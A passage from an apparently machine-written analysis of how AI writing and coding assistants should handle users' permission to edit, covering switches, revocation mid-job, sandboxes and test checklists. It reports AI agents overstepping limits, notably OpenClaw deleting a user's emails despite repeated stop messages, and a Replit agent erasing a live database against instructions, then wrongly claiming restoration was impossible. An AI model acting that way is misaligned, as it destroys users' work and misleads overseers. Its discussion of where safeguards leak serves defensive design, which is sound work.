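This is positive only if she catches more than about 71 per cent of unwanted edits. If she catches 60 per cent, as Yan's first group did, she loses about 0.6 minutes per edit. If she catches 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did, she loses 2.8 minutes, only slightly less than the 3 minutes she loses when the assistant edits without asking. She loses nothing if direct editing is blocked. These catch rates come from very different tasks and are only illustrative, but they suggest that asking first is a much weaker safeguard than it would be if she always answered correctly.

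Revoking the permission doesn't remove the need for review. Maria would still get suggestions, and if she clicks "accept all" without reading them, she ends up with much the same text as before. But if she does nothing, her own sentences stay in place, whereas direct edits would already have replaced them.

These studies count against frequent prompts, and a company that offers Maria nothing else can't claim to have given her much control. But none of them tested a switch that stops direct editing while leaving the rest of the assistant available. They also measured dangerous or unrequested actions, which researchers can score as right or wrong, and no such standard exists for a harmless edit that Maria asked for but dislikes. The 89 per cent catch rate doesn't apply to ordinary edits to her report either, because auto mode doesn't review them.

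A more relevant experiment would ask people to finish their own reports with an assistant that sometimes changes the meaning of their text. Some people would have the switch that revokes its permission to rewrite, and others would only get prompts. Researchers could then count how many changes in meaning survived in the final version and how many useful edits people gave up to prevent them.

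## When may a product refuse or limit the user's choice?

A company may want to keep direct editing on when Maria wants to turn it off. Its broadest justification is product integrity, the maker's interest in software that works as designed, safely and consistently, for everyone who relies on it. The term can cover features that depend on editing, the soundness of stored data, security repairs, duties to co-authors, employers or regulators, safeguards for third parties, the cost of supporting many settings, or the company's wish for people to use its AI. Some of these are good reasons to limit what a user can refuse, but very few require an assistant to rewrite her report.

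### What product integrity can mean

Some features consist entirely of editing. If Maria asks the assistant to keep her report in line with the sales spreadsheet and then revokes its permission to edit, the updates will stop, and the company isn't to blame. But the company can warn her that the figures are no longer current and leave the rest of the product running. Even a product sold on its AI can keep its other features running without it. Zed (2025), which calls its program the world's fastest AI code editor, added a setting that turns off all the AI features. A tool that only cleans up invoices is different, because revoking its permission to edit leaves nothing to use.

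A word processor also makes changes that don't involve rewording, such as converting a file to another format, saving it, or merging Maria's changes with Tom's. Stopping one of these operations halfway could corrupt the report, so a company has good reason not to let users do that. But none of them requires a language model to write new text, so the company can leave them outside the AI permission. The exception is a merge in which Maria and Tom have both changed the same sentence and the assistant writes a compromise. If Maria has banned the assistant's edits, the software can show both versions and let them choose.

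The case for compulsory security repairs is strong, since a compromised computer can be used to attack other people. But these repairs change the program, not the documents people write with it, and they can arrive without new AI features. Microsoft followed version 1.119 of its code editor, VS Code, with a separate update, 1.119.1, to address security issues, according to *Visual Studio Code 1.119* (2026). Updates can also preserve a user's choices. In *AI controls are coming to Firefox*, Mozilla promises that its browser will keep users' AI preferences across updates.

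Security is harder to separate from the user's work when that work is a program, because a developer who bans AI edits might leave a hole in code that thousands of people will run. But an AI can look for holes without being allowed to fix them. GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing code, offers an AI scan that looks for vulnerabilities in proposed changes. A project could refuse to publish the code until a developer had fixed what the scan found.

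Duties to employers and regulators often concern records. Suppose an auditor asks Maria's employer how the 12 per cent figure got into the report. Revoking the assistant's permission wouldn't damage the record of changes, and it would leave fewer changes to explain. The company can keep that record, and stop Maria from deleting it, without making her let the assistant edit her work. Co-authors may worry instead that someone's assistant will publish a change before they have seen it. Limiting the assistant's power to publish is enough to prevent this. GitHub, for example, lets developers give automated tools a key that can only prepare a new version of a software package for review.

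### The cost of more switches

Every setting makes a product harder to test. A word processor with eight independent on/off switches for its AI features would have 2⁸ = 256 configurations, or 1,024 across four platforms, and a fault might appear in only one of them.

Suppose the company replaces the eight switches with one master switch that can turn AI editing off for this document, for all of Maria's documents, or for the whole organisation. Including "on", the switch has four settings, or 16 across four platforms. Even if people could set each of these three levels independently, each platform would have only 2³ = 8 combinations.

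The figure of 256 overstates the testing needed, though. Raunak, Kuhn and colleagues explain in *Combinatorial testing for building reliable systems* (2024) that most defects come from interactions between two to six settings, and that a single test can cover many such interactions. SBA Research (2019), a computer security research centre, gives the example of ten on/off options. They have 1,024 combinations, but 13 tests are enough to cover all 8 possible settings of each of the 120 groups of three options. If two options are dropped, the same tests still cover every group of three among the other eight, so eight switches need no more than 13 tests to catch any fault that involves three or fewer of them.

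The saving grows with the number of switches. Kuhn calculates that 34 switches have about 17 billion combinations, but that 33 tests cover every three-way interaction and 85 cover every four-way one. The saving shrinks if faults depend on more settings at once. Any six switches have 64 combinations, so a company worried about six-way faults would need at least 64 tests, even if its product had only eight switches.

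Besides testing, engineers have to make sure the existing switches control each new feature. VS Code has a single setting that, according to Microsoft's *AI settings reference*, disables and hides its built-in AI features. A member of the VS Code team who posts as bpasero has acknowledged that the setting may occasionally fail to cover a new AI feature, and said the team tries to fix such cases quickly. Keeping eight switches reliable would presumably be harder.

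The cost argument therefore supports having fewer, broader controls, but not having none. One editing switch only doubles the number of combinations of settings, and some companies already support many more. Firefox gained a switch that blocks all its AI features in February 2026, along with separate controls for five of them, according to Privacy Guides' *Firefox 148 Releases with Promised AI Killswitch Feature* (2026). Posit's *Configure AI features* lists seven settings for turning off individual AI features in Positron, the company's code editor. Word already supports Copilot chat with editing turned off, so Microsoft would only have to save the user's choice.

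Meta used to let advertisers who manage campaigns through their own software accept or refuse a bundle of automatic ad changes called standard enhancements. Meta (2025) replaced that choice with a separate one for each feature. This gave advertisers finer control, but a single-image ad had four features, so refusing everything took four decisions instead of one, and Meta had to support 16 combinations instead of two. Also offering a master switch would have made refusal easier without adding a new combination to test.

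### Powers and safeguards

Taking a power away from an assistant usually adds no risk to other people. If Maria stops it from editing, they read what she wrote, as they would have before she had an assistant. Taking away a safeguard can add risk, because other people may depend on it without knowing that she can turn it off. A company could reasonably let users remove powers freely but limit their ability to remove safeguards, although this rule is hard to apply to functions that are both.

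Suppose the report has an appendix listing warehouse staff who were off sick, and the assistant replaces their names with numbers before Maria sends it to an outside consultant. Redaction is a kind of editing, so a ban on editing would turn it off, and the staff would be harmed. Because the harm comes from sharing the names, the software could leave Maria's own copy unchanged but refuse to send the appendix until she removed the names or approved a redacted copy. That would also give her a chance to catch mistakes, such as a name the assistant missed.

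Accessibility requirements can also conflict with a ban on editing. If Maria's employer has to publish reports that blind readers can use, each chart needs a written description for screen-reading software. The assistant could add these, but not if Maria has banned it from editing. The employer can refuse to publish the report until every chart has a description, and still let Maria write them. Her descriptions may be better, since the assistant might write "a chart with four bars" when readers need to know that sales in the north fell.

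Sometimes the software can make the change for the reader without altering the author's file. YouTube lets viewers turn on Stable volume, which evens out the loud and quiet parts of a video, and Voice boost, which makes speech easier to hear. According to YouTube's help page *Video & audio quality enhancements*, as of May 2026, viewers may lose some of these controls if a creator turns enhancements off for the channel, but viewers' accessibility settings may take precedence in some cases. That exception seems right. A composer may want the quiet passages to stay quiet, but someone who can't hear them has a good reason to turn them up, and doing so doesn't change the composer's upload.

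The third hard case is a manual mode that proves less safe than the automated one. In Anthropic's test, the reviewing model stopped dangerous commands far more often than people did. Switching from auto mode to Manual mode prevents the assistant from acting without asking, but it also removes the reviewing model's check. The company has a reasonable case for keeping that check on, especially for commands that reach a database other people use. It could keep the check and still ask Maria for approval or let her ban direct edits.

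Revoking an assistant's permission can occasionally put others at risk too. If an assistant keeps the doses in a hospital handbook up to date and the handbook's editor revokes its permission, nurses may keep reading an old dose. A company could mark the page as out of date or hide it until a pharmacist has checked it. Either would protect patients better than forcing the editor to accept the assistant's edits, since the assistant could also get a dose wrong.

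### Edits that serve the company

Companies also want people to use the AI they have paid to build. Revocation harms that interest, but a company can still encourage use by improving or advertising the feature. Several companies have instead changed people's work without asking, or made the changes hard to refuse. Most of these cases involved videos, adverts or code rather than documents, and some did not involve an assistant.

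In 2025, YouTube altered some creators' Shorts, its short vertical videos, after they had uploaded them. The musician Rick Beato noticed that a clip of one of his interviews looked filtered, according to TechRadar's *YouTube admits it’s been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning* (2025). YouTube's Rene Ritchie said the company was experimenting with "traditional machine learning technology" to reduce blur and noise, as PetaPixel's *YouTube is Secretly Editing Users’ Videos Without Their Consent* (2025) reported. He compared it to the processing in a modern smartphone. But phone users see the processed picture before they publish it, as TechRadar points out, whereas these creators had already approved their videos.

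After weeks of criticism, Ritchie announced on 26 August that YouTube was working on an opt-out. By May 2026, creators could turn off visual and audio enhancements, but only for future uploads. YouTube has been more careful with a feature that raises the resolution of older or low-quality videos, promising in *5 new features to help creators shine on TV screens* to keep the original files, let creators opt out and let viewers watch the original resolution. It could have treated the Shorts the same way. The experiment may also have served viewers, some of whom probably liked the clearer picture, but a blurry video wasn't a danger to anyone.

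The complaints about Meta are more serious because advertisers say their refusals didn't last. Brie Read, chief executive of the clothing brand Snag Tights, told Marketing Brew that the company found Meta's AI tools had altered its ads without its knowledge (*Meta’s AI push has made its way into ad creative*, 2026). The agency Formada Social said AI features came back on after it had disabled them, even when it copied ads it had already approved. Meta replied that advertisers can opt out of AI creative testing at any time in their account settings and are "always in control of their experience". It declined to comment on the record about the specific examples.

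Meta has partly addressed the problem. In Marketing Brew's *How Meta’s AI push is changing ad creation* (2026), a spokesperson said that since March the company had saved an advertiser's opt-out for future campaigns instead of returning to the default, which was on. But several agencies still told Business Insider about a bug that turned AI settings back on, according to The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools*. EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI ad tools are creating new risks for marketers* reports that one executive said such bugs had affected most of their 15 clients. These accounts come from advertisers and don't show how common the fault was, but Meta's March change implies that opt-outs hadn't always carried over before.

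In June, the outdoor retailer REI ran an ad showing a bicycle with an extra pair of handlebars. REI told PPC Land that Meta had "auto-enrolled" it in the tool that altered the photo. Meta told Business Insider, which was investigating the issue more widely, that AI can make mistakes and that advertisers are responsible for reviewing what it produces. That is hard to accept when an advertiser doesn't know the tool is on. Meta's reply also leaves out customers. Read objected that an AI-made picture of a handbag that never existed is effectively a scam on the person who buys it, so an advertiser's refusal to use the tool may protect customers too.

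Meta says that it doesn't penalise advertisers for opting out of automation, and that most advertisers get better results with it, according to its data. It also says that manual controls may reduce some of the benefits, and that its system may prompt advertisers to turn automation back on. One media director told Marketing Brew that she felt pressure to try the lower-risk changes so that her clients' ads wouldn't suffer. If automation does work better, it's fair that advertisers who turn it off lose its benefits. Repeated prompts are harder to defend, and Mozilla promises not to remind people about AI features they have blocked.

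TikTok's dispute with Finji, a small games publisher, shows that an AI opt-out may not cover every product. According to Engadget's *Tunic publisher claims TikTok ran 'racist, sexist' AI ads*, Finji says TikTok used AI to turn one of the publisher's characters into a racist, sexualised image, although the publisher had turned the AI settings off. Kotaku reports that TikTok eventually stopped disputing that it had made unauthorised changes. TikTok told Finji that the campaign had included a type of ad for which it didn't guarantee an opt-out, but declined to comment on the record. Advertisers need to know about such an exception before they buy the ad.

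Two cases closer to Maria's involve Microsoft's programming tools. In March 2026, a colleague of the developer Zach Manson asked GitHub's Copilot to correct a typo in a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. Copilot also edited Manson's description of the change, adding a line that promoted an app called Raycast. TechSpot (2026) reported that a search found more than 11,000 pull requests with nearly identical messages. Raycast's developers denied having an advertising deal. GitHub told Windows Latest (2026) that it had no plans to carry advertising and that a "programming logic issue" had put product tips in the wrong place. But Copilot's product manager, Tim Rogers, said that letting Copilot change pull requests written by people had been "the wrong judgment call", which sounds more like a decision than a bug. GitHub removed the tips.

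The following month, Microsoft changed a default in VS Code so that it credited Copilot as a co-author of users' saved code changes. It's FOSS's *Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot as a Git Co-Author* reports that the company didn't announce the change, and that the credit appeared even for people who had turned AI features off. VS Code added the credit after users had finished their last check. The employee who approved the change apologised and explained that some customers expect the editor to record AI-generated code. Recording AI-generated code is a legitimate purpose, but false credits don't serve it. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports one developer's worry about seeming to break an employer's rules on AI. Microsoft turned the feature off by default again, but users still had to correct their records. 3GPP's *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code*,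 for example, is a request to remove the false credit from a standards project's records.

### A test for refusal

Before making an edit compulsory, a designer could first ask whom it protects. If it protects only the user's own work, the user should be able to decline it. The designer should also ask whether the product works without the edit. If it does, the edit isn't technically necessary. If only one feature fails, the company can turn off that feature instead of requiring the edit.

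The designer should also ask who would be harmed if the user refuses the edit, and whether a narrower limit would work as well, such as blocking publication or giving readers their own setting. A user who refuses typo corrections accepts the result herself, but refusing an update to a drug dose could harm a patient who had no say in the decision. The company has a good case for overriding a refusal only if the edit protects other people, they would be harmed without it, and no narrower limit would protect them.

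| Edit | Whom it protects | Does the product work without it? | Narrower limit | Who bears the cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightening Maria's prose | Nobody else | Yes | Suggest the change | Maria |
| Removing staff names | The staff | Yes | Block sharing until the names are gone | The staff, if the names get out |
| Describing charts | Blind readers | Yes | Require a description before publication | Blind readers, if nobody writes one |
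| Sharpening a Short | Nobody, though viewers may like it | Yes | Let viewers choose | Viewers, slightly |
| Altering an ad | Nobody, though it may sell more | Yes | Show the advertiser the new version first | The advertiser, and Meta if the ad does worse |
| Adding a product tip | Nobody | Yes | Show the tip in Copilot's own window | GitHub |

None of these edits justifies overriding the user, but a few others might. Suppose Maria pastes the password for a customer database into a page that the whole company can already read. It's too late to block publication, and a suggestion to delete the password would leave it on the page until she noticed. The customers would bear most of the risk. The software could reasonably hide the password immediately, despite her ban on edits, as long as it told her and kept the original where only she could see it. It would have no reason to rewrite the rest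 of the sentence. Someone would still have to change the password.

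## How should the permission switch behave, and what makes it hold?

Users can refuse most edits without harming anyone else, so a product needs a way to refuse them that still works after the assistant has started. In a February 2026 incident, the refusal existed only as chat messages.

Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks on its owner's computer and accounts. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), she said she asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. It began deleting messages anyway. Her screenshot shows her writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept running commands to clear out old mail. She couldn't stop it from her phone. She ran to the computer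 running it and killed its processes, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

Windows Central reports that Yue lost hundreds of emails. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a professor who told a conference that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. The smaller loss fits the screenshot better, because one of the commands spared recent messages and those on a "keep" list.

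Yue said the same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She thought her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the conversation and lost her instruction in the process, but she wasn't sure this was the whole explanation. She had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed one. Losing the first instruction also doesn't explain why her later messages had no effect. They may have waited in a queue until the agent finished what it was doing.

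The agent apologised and saved a rule to its memory about getting approval first. Version 2026.2.24 of the software added more phrases that stop the agent, including "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" and "do not do that", but each works only when it is the whole message (OpenClaw, 2026). Typing "stop, those are my tax emails" may still not stop it. A stop phrase also ends only the current run, without revoking the agent's permission to delete mail in the next one.

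Yue had no control she could reach from her phone, and the agent's access to her email allowed it to delete messages. A good switch has to deal with both problems.

### What the switch should do

The switch should cover every change the assistant can make to the contents of the chosen work, whichever tool it uses. Maria could apply it to one document, a folder or everything she owns. Its label should describe the result, such as "The assistant can't change this report," because labels that describe how a control works can mislead people. In CoCo, the coding assistant made by the data company Snowflake, the Reset Tool Confirmations command clears every "Always allow" the user has given but, according to Snowflake's *Permission modes*, doesn't change the approval mode. A user in Bypass mode, which approves almost everything, could run the reset and still see hardly any prompts.

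By default, the assistant should only suggest changes to work that a person wrote, because someone who has never opened the settings hasn't agreed to more. If the assistant created the file, direct editing is a sensible default until the user starts writing in it, because none of the user's own work is there to lose. The suggestion-only default makes a new product slower for people who would have been happy with direct edits. The company can offer them direct editing on first use, as long as it says which files the offer covers.

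A refusal should last until Maria withdraws it, but a grant can expire, because she then only has to answer a question, whereas an expired refusal lets in edits she has already said she doesn't want. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on approval systems, limits an approval to 15 minutes and cancels it if the approved content changes. Those rules suit the lecture's example of publishing students' grades but would be tiresome for a draft report. According to Anthropic, approving file edits from a prompt in Claude Code lasts until the session ends, whereas choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command usually carries over to future sessions in the same project. The longer grant therefore covers commands, which can do much more than edit a file.

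A grant of permission should also apply more narrowly than a refusal. Snowflake applies CoCo's approval mode to every chat in every project on the machine, now and in future. That scope would suit a refusal, but a user who turns on Bypass for a throwaway project also turns it on for the project that holds her customers' records.

Maria needs to see, beside the text, whether the assistant can edit it. Claude Code shows the current mode in its status bar. A mode's name isn't always enough, because Tom's or the administrator's settings may override hers. Her settings page could then show editing as off while the assistant edits her report. OpenClaw has a command that lists the policy requested, the policy on the computer, and the policy that results from combining them. A writer mainly needs the result, in words such as "Suggestions only, set by you on 3 March".

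Turning editing off should take no more effort than turning it on, and the user should be able to do it from any device she can use to give the assistant work. Claude Code sometimes adds "Yes, and switch to auto mode" to its prompts for shell commands. A matching "No, and stop editing" would let her refuse just as quickly. Permission should also be hard to grant by accident. Anthropic says that in versions of Claude Code before 2.1.235, pressing Shift+Tab while writing a comment on a file prompt approved that action for the rest of the session and discarded the comment. A user could apparently trigger this approval even while explaining why she objected.

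Updates should not change Maria's refusal. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, users who had saved a different mode could keep it by declining the offer to switch. An OpenClaw upgrade was riskier for people who had never made a choice. If they ran several agents on one shared installation and had left certain settings out, agents could now read other agents' conversations, including those of other users. OpenClaw warned them about this and told them to review access before upgrading. A safer design would record the default that people have been relying on and ask before widening it. If an update adds a tool that lets the assistant redraw charts, Maria's existing refusal should cover her charts.

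Only Maria, or someone entitled to overrule her, should be able to turn editing back on. Reopening a file, signing in on a new laptop or accepting one suggestion shouldn't do it. If the administrator overrules her, she should get a notice before the next edit.

When a user revokes the permission, only features that need it should stop working, and the software should name them. Otherwise a company could make refusal harder by tying unrelated features, such as chat, to the switch, and people would accept rewriting to keep those features.

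### Helper agents, scheduled jobs and old sessions

An assistant can pass work to helper agents, so a user's refusal has to apply to them too. According to Anthropic, as of May 2026, when the main agent was in accept-edits, auto or bypass mode, helpers built with the company's toolkit inherited that mode, and a developer couldn't set a stricter one for an individual helper. Deny rules still applied. A better design would give a helper no more permissions than the agent that started it, allow stricter limits, and apply a revocation to helpers that are already working.

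A scheduled job can run under a permission the user granted when setting it up, even if the user has since revoked it. In two of its three modes, Snowflake's CoCo asks before creating an automation, because the automation keeps running after the chat ends. Snowflake also suggests that users run a new automation once and approve the tools it needs, so that later runs go ahead without prompts. If Maria sets one up in June and revokes permission to edit in July, every run after that should follow the new setting.

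Delays make this more likely to go wrong. When Anthropic announced scheduled tasks for Cowork in February 2026, it said the app would skip a task if the computer was asleep and run it once the computer woke (quoted in Willison, 2026). An edit scheduled for Friday night could therefore run on Monday, after Maria had withdrawn permission on Sunday. OpenClaw's *Release notes* for version 2026.9.2 say that eligible interrupted tasks resume after a restart. That is useful after a power cut, but Yue finally stopped her agent by killing the processes. Software that resumes tasks has to distinguish a crash from a deliberate stop.

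The software should check the permission immediately before each write, rather than when the session, helper or schedule begins. This solves all these cases, including the old Cowork conversations that kept their access to a folder. UT Austin recommends the same check for approvals in general, because the facts a person relied on may have changed before the action happens.

### Off, suggest only or ask first

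When Maria revokes direct editing, the software could turn the assistant off in that document, return it to suggesting changes, or make it ask before each edit.

"Suggest only" is the best default because it removes the power she objected to and little else. It also lets an overnight job finish and leave its suggestions for the morning, whereas a job that needs approval stalls at the first request. Snowflake accepts such stalls in unattended work because it considers them safer than automatic approval.

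Claude Code's plan mode is close to suggest only, but a single approval ends it. When the user accepts a plan, the program starts editing, either in auto mode or with a prompt for each edit, as the user chooses. Anthropic designed it for people who want to plan a job and then have the assistant do it, and it works well for that, but it would be a poor model for Maria's switch. If she accepts a shorter sentence about Leeds, the software should insert that sentence and keep everything else as a suggestion.

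Yan argues that "ask first" isn't a neutral compromise between "never" and "always", because people often approved overreach when asked. For ordinary prose, it has little advantage over suggesting edits, and it interrupts more. It makes more sense for actions that can't appear as marks in a margin, such as deleting a file or emailing the report to the board. For these, the prompt should show exactly what will happen and to whom. UT Austin warns that when a person approves a goal, such as "fix grades and notify everyone", the assistant works out the recipients and values after the person has agreed.

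Yan suggests several ways to make permission requests less tiresome. The product could show examples of what each rule would cover and estimate how often the rule would interrupt the user. After repeated approvals, the product could propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one colleague. Both ideas would help people who choose to be asked. Yan also proposes a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. This would work badly for Maria after she has revoked permission, because if she went to lunch, every countdown would run out and every edit would go through. According to UT Austin's lecture, software should never treat an absent operator as having given permission.

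Maria should also be able to choose Off for text she doesn't want the assistant to read, and for drafting sessions in which its suggestions might influence her style.

### Revoking permission halfway through a job

Suppose Maria asks the assistant to replace "client" with "customer" in a staff handbook of ten files that each use the word 12 times. After it has finished four files, she notices that it has also renamed a supplier, Client Logistics, so she revokes its permission to edit. By then it has made 5 of the 12 changes in the fifth file.

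| What the software does | Files 1–4 | File 5 | Files 6–10 | Changes in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | New term | 5 new, 7 old | Old term | 53 of 120 |
| Finishes the current file | New term | New term | Old term | 60 of 120 |
| Returns to the start | Old term | Old term | Old term | 0 of 120 |

Stopping at once leaves the fifth file inconsistent, but the assistant makes no more edits after she has refused them. Finishing the file makes it consistent, but requires seven more changes that may repeat the mistake she has just seen. The handbook is inconsistent either way, since five files still say "client". In other cases the current file could be a 400-page manual, and finishing it could mean many more edits.

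Restoring the original files would give her a consistent handbook, but the software would have to write to five files immediately after she told it to stop writing, and it could overwrite a correction that she or Tom had made by hand in the meantime. It would also throw away dozens of changes that were probably right. She may have revoked permission only to check the first four files before going on.

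The software can't tell which of these she wants, so it should stop at once and let her choose. The only exception is a save that has already begun, which it should complete so that the file still opens. Then it should use its own record of changes to list the four finished files, the partly changed one and the five untouched ones, and offer to finish file five or undo the job. If she turns editing back on a week later, the assistant shouldn't resume at file five unless she asks.

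One exception is when the assistant is moving a paragraph between files. If it has removed the paragraph from one file but not yet added it to the other, stopping would lose the text, so the software should complete or reverse that one move. Program code is harder, because a half-finished renaming can stop the program from running. For such jobs, the assistant should work on a copy and replace all ten files together at the end. If Maria revokes permission before then, the default should be to return to the start, because the originals are untouched and need no further edits. A "stop after this file" button beside the main one would let the assistant finish the current file if she prefers.

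None of this helps if the revocation takes effect too late. Before version 2.1.234 of Claude Code, a user who opened the permissions screen while the assistant was working had to wait until it finished its turn. If the assistant renamed the term in all ten files in one turn, the refusal would have come after all ten had changed. Anthropic now applies a new rule from the assistant's next action in the same turn. If the assistant edited each file in a separate action and the user revoked permission during the fifth, it would finish only that file. If one command changed all ten files, it could still finish before the rule applied. A company that promises its assistant will stop at once therefore needs to make running commands interruptible or divide large jobs into small actions.

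Administrators' changes can also take effect late. In versions of Claude Code before 2.1.251, a session already in auto mode stayed in it until the session ended, even after an administrator turned auto mode off for the organisation. Anthropic says the session now leaves auto mode and displays a message when the new setting reaches it.

### What makes a refusal hold

How well Maria's refusal holds depends on what prevents the next edit. From weakest to strongest, a product can rely on a request in the conversation, a rule in the model's standing instructions, automated review, or an enforced boundary outside the model. Michael and Roesner's survey uses a similar order, from systems that depend on the agent's compliance to checks that involve no AI.

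A request in conversation is the weakest kind of switch because the model has to remember it, interpret it and comply. Yue's first instruction was lost, and her later ones were ignored or came too late. An earlier case shows that repeating the request may not help. In July 2025, SaaStr, a company that runs events for software founders, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. According to UT Austin, the agent had been told repeatedly not to change the code. On the ninth day, it ran a command against the live database that erased records for about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The agent had a single credential that worked for both the test system and the live one, so nothing outside the model enforced the instructions.

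Standing instructions are somewhat stronger because the software can give them to the model in every session, so they're less likely to disappear from a long conversation. The rule that OpenClaw wrote to its memory after the incident is one example. It may make another deletion less likely, but it still depends on the agent following it. Anthropic says the same limit applies to CLAUDE.md, the file where Claude Code users keep standing instructions.

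Automated review can block an action even when the assistant has forgotten or misread the user's request. It can also judge things that a simple rule can't, such as whether an action matches the request. But its judgement varies, and it can let through actions it should have blocked. Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety, and Snowflake says that CoCo's version isn't a security boundary. If the reviewer breaks down, asking the user or denying the action is safer than letting it through unreviewed. CoCo goes back to asking the user, while Claude Code denies the action when it relies on review by Anthropic's servers and gets no verdict.

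An enforced boundary is the strongest of the four. If Maria's folder is read-only for the assistant, it can't save changes there, however good its reasons seem. If her email provider has given the assistant a credential that lets it read and label messages but not delete them, the provider's server rejects any attempt to delete one. With that kind of credential, Yue's agent could not have emptied her inbox, however badly it misunderstood her.

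The boundary has to protect the file itself, because blocking an edit command achieves little if another permitted tool can change it. A model that can't use one tool may try another to finish the job, even if it isn't trying to get round the user's refusal. Even a rule aimed at a particular command can miss some forms of it. Anthropic explains that such a rule matches the command's text, so it covers the form Claude usually writes but isn't a security boundary around the program.

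For this reason, Anthropic recommends adding a sandbox, which uses the operating system to limit what commands can reach. The University of Vermont notes that these limits also apply to every program those commands start, and that they hold whatever the command does. The sandbox doesn't cover the assistant's built-in file tools, so protecting a folder takes both a sandbox and permission rules. According to teaching slides from the University of Texas at Austin, the sandbox is off by default, so a user who has only set rules may have less protection than she thinks.

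A sandbox on Maria's laptop also can't protect a copy of the report stored online if the assistant can change it through the storage company's service. The company has to block the change, which it can do only if it can tell the assistant apart from Maria. If the assistant signs in as her, removing its write access would remove hers too. Makers should give the assistant its own identity, with write access that Maria can revoke separately.

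Limits enforced by software are crude: it can lock a file, but it can't enforce "improve the style and leave the quotations alone" unless it knows which words are quotations. Users will still need instructions and review for limits like that. Blocking all edits is much simpler, so there is little excuse for relying on the model to comply.

### Can a model sort the tools?

A user may want to ban every deletion across her email, calendar and storage, rather than protect a particular file, but each service has its own tools with technical names. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort tools by what they do, then applies the user's "allow", "ask" or "never" rule for that kind of action. The model sorts each tool by its name, description and accepted inputs, without information about what the assistant is about to do with it.

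To test the sorting, Yan collected 538 tools and chose 120, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people labelled each tool independently. Yan used 20 tools to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 to test it. The model matched the people's main label for 90 per cent of the test tools but got the complete set of labels right for only 69 per cent. The complete set matters because one tool may both change a file and send it to somebody.

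Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rule missed 14 per cent of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of those it should have left alone. When the program sent doubtful cases to the user, 11 per cent could still pass without review, and unnecessary interventions rose to 7 per cent.

At those rates, in a product with 20 tools that can delete things and 80 that can't, a ban on deletion would on average miss 2.8 of the 20 and wrongly stop 3.2 of the 80. Asking the user about doubtful cases would cut the misses to 2.2 but raise the unnecessary stops and questions to 5.6. The user could approve a deletion when asked, so the real gain might be smaller.

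Asking helped so little because the model's confidence fell below the level at which the program would ask for only 3 of the 120 tools, so most mistakes were made above that level. The model's labels still varied. When Yan had it sort ten difficult tools ten times each, half of them received different action labels from one run to another, while ten clear tools got the same labels every time.

The sorter might do better in an ordinary product, because Yan chose hard cases, but it might do worse with tools whose descriptions are misleading, which Yan didn't test. Yan concludes that the sorter isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own, and that seems right, since the ban lets one tool in seven through. A company could still use the sorter to draft the labels, have a person check them when it adds a tool, and block any unchecked tool.

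Maria's switch mostly avoids this problem. If the software makes her folder read-only for the assistant, nobody has to identify which of 100 tools can write. Sorting the tools matters more for sending, spending and deleting across many services, where there is no single folder to lock.

### Checks for any product

A tester can check most of this without seeing the product's code. She should use copies of files that don't matter and compare them with the originals after each test, instead of asking the assistant what it did. In the Replit case, the agent wrongly said that restoring the database was impossible.

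| Check | The product passes if |
|---|---|
| Turn editing off, then ask for an edit | The file is unchanged, and the assistant offers a suggestion |
| Ask for the same change through each other tool and app the product provides | The file is unchanged every time |
| Ask a question about the text | The assistant still answers |
| Accept one suggestion | Only that change appears, and editing stays off |
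| Close the file, restart the app and sign in on another device | Editing is still off, and the screen says so |
| Install an update | Editing is still off, including for any new tools |
| Reopen a conversation from before the revocation and ask for an edit | The file is unchanged |
| Continue a conversation until the software condenses it, then ask for an edit | The file is unchanged |
| Schedule an edit, revoke permission, and let the computer sleep past the scheduled time | The file is unchanged after the computer wakes |
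| Start a ten-file job that uses helper agents, then revoke permission from a phone | No new edit begins after the revocation, and the software lists what changed |
| Count the steps needed to turn editing on and off | Turning it off takes no more steps |

A single passed check is stronger evidence when the operating system blocks the write, because repeating the same check should give the same result. If a model decides whether to write, the tester needs many attempts. An assistant that ignores a refusal one time in ten would still pass five independent checks in a row about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). It would take 29 checks to bring that chance below 5 per cent, and the tester should start again whenever the company changes the model.

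If a product fails any of the checks that should leave a file unchanged, its switch isn't enough to protect finished work. Until the company fixes it, Maria should keep her final figures somewhere the assistant can't access.

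## What can be restored after permission is withdrawn?

Revoking the assistant's permission to edit prevents further changes but doesn't undo earlier ones. If Maria revokes it in July, any wording the assistant has replaced since May stays replaced. She needs a way to recover her own text, and the one she has may also remove work she wants to keep.

### Undo, tracked changes, versions, checkpoints and backups

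Undo usually reverses the latest change first, so it works best when Maria notices an edit immediately. It can be riskier in a shared file. Stewen and Kleppmann (2024), in *Undo and Redo Support for Replicated Registers*, tested six collaborative programs, including Google Sheets and the online version of Excel. In five of them, undoing your own change to a cell or shape also removed anyone else's later change to it. Suppose Tom changes a figure from 12 to 13 and Maria corrects it to 14. If Tom then presses undo, the cell goes back to 12. The sixth program, Miro, blocked the undo instead.

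Tracked changes let a user reject one edit and keep the next. Copilot can now track its changes in Word word by word, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft Copilot in Word can now track changes and manage comments*. But tracking doesn't mark edits made while it was off, and once someone accepts a change, tracking can no longer restore the old wording.

Version history keeps earlier copies of the whole document, so it can recover text even if nobody was tracking changes. But restoring a copy discards everything written since. A user can instead open the old copy beside the current one and move sentences across by hand, which is slow but keeps the later work.

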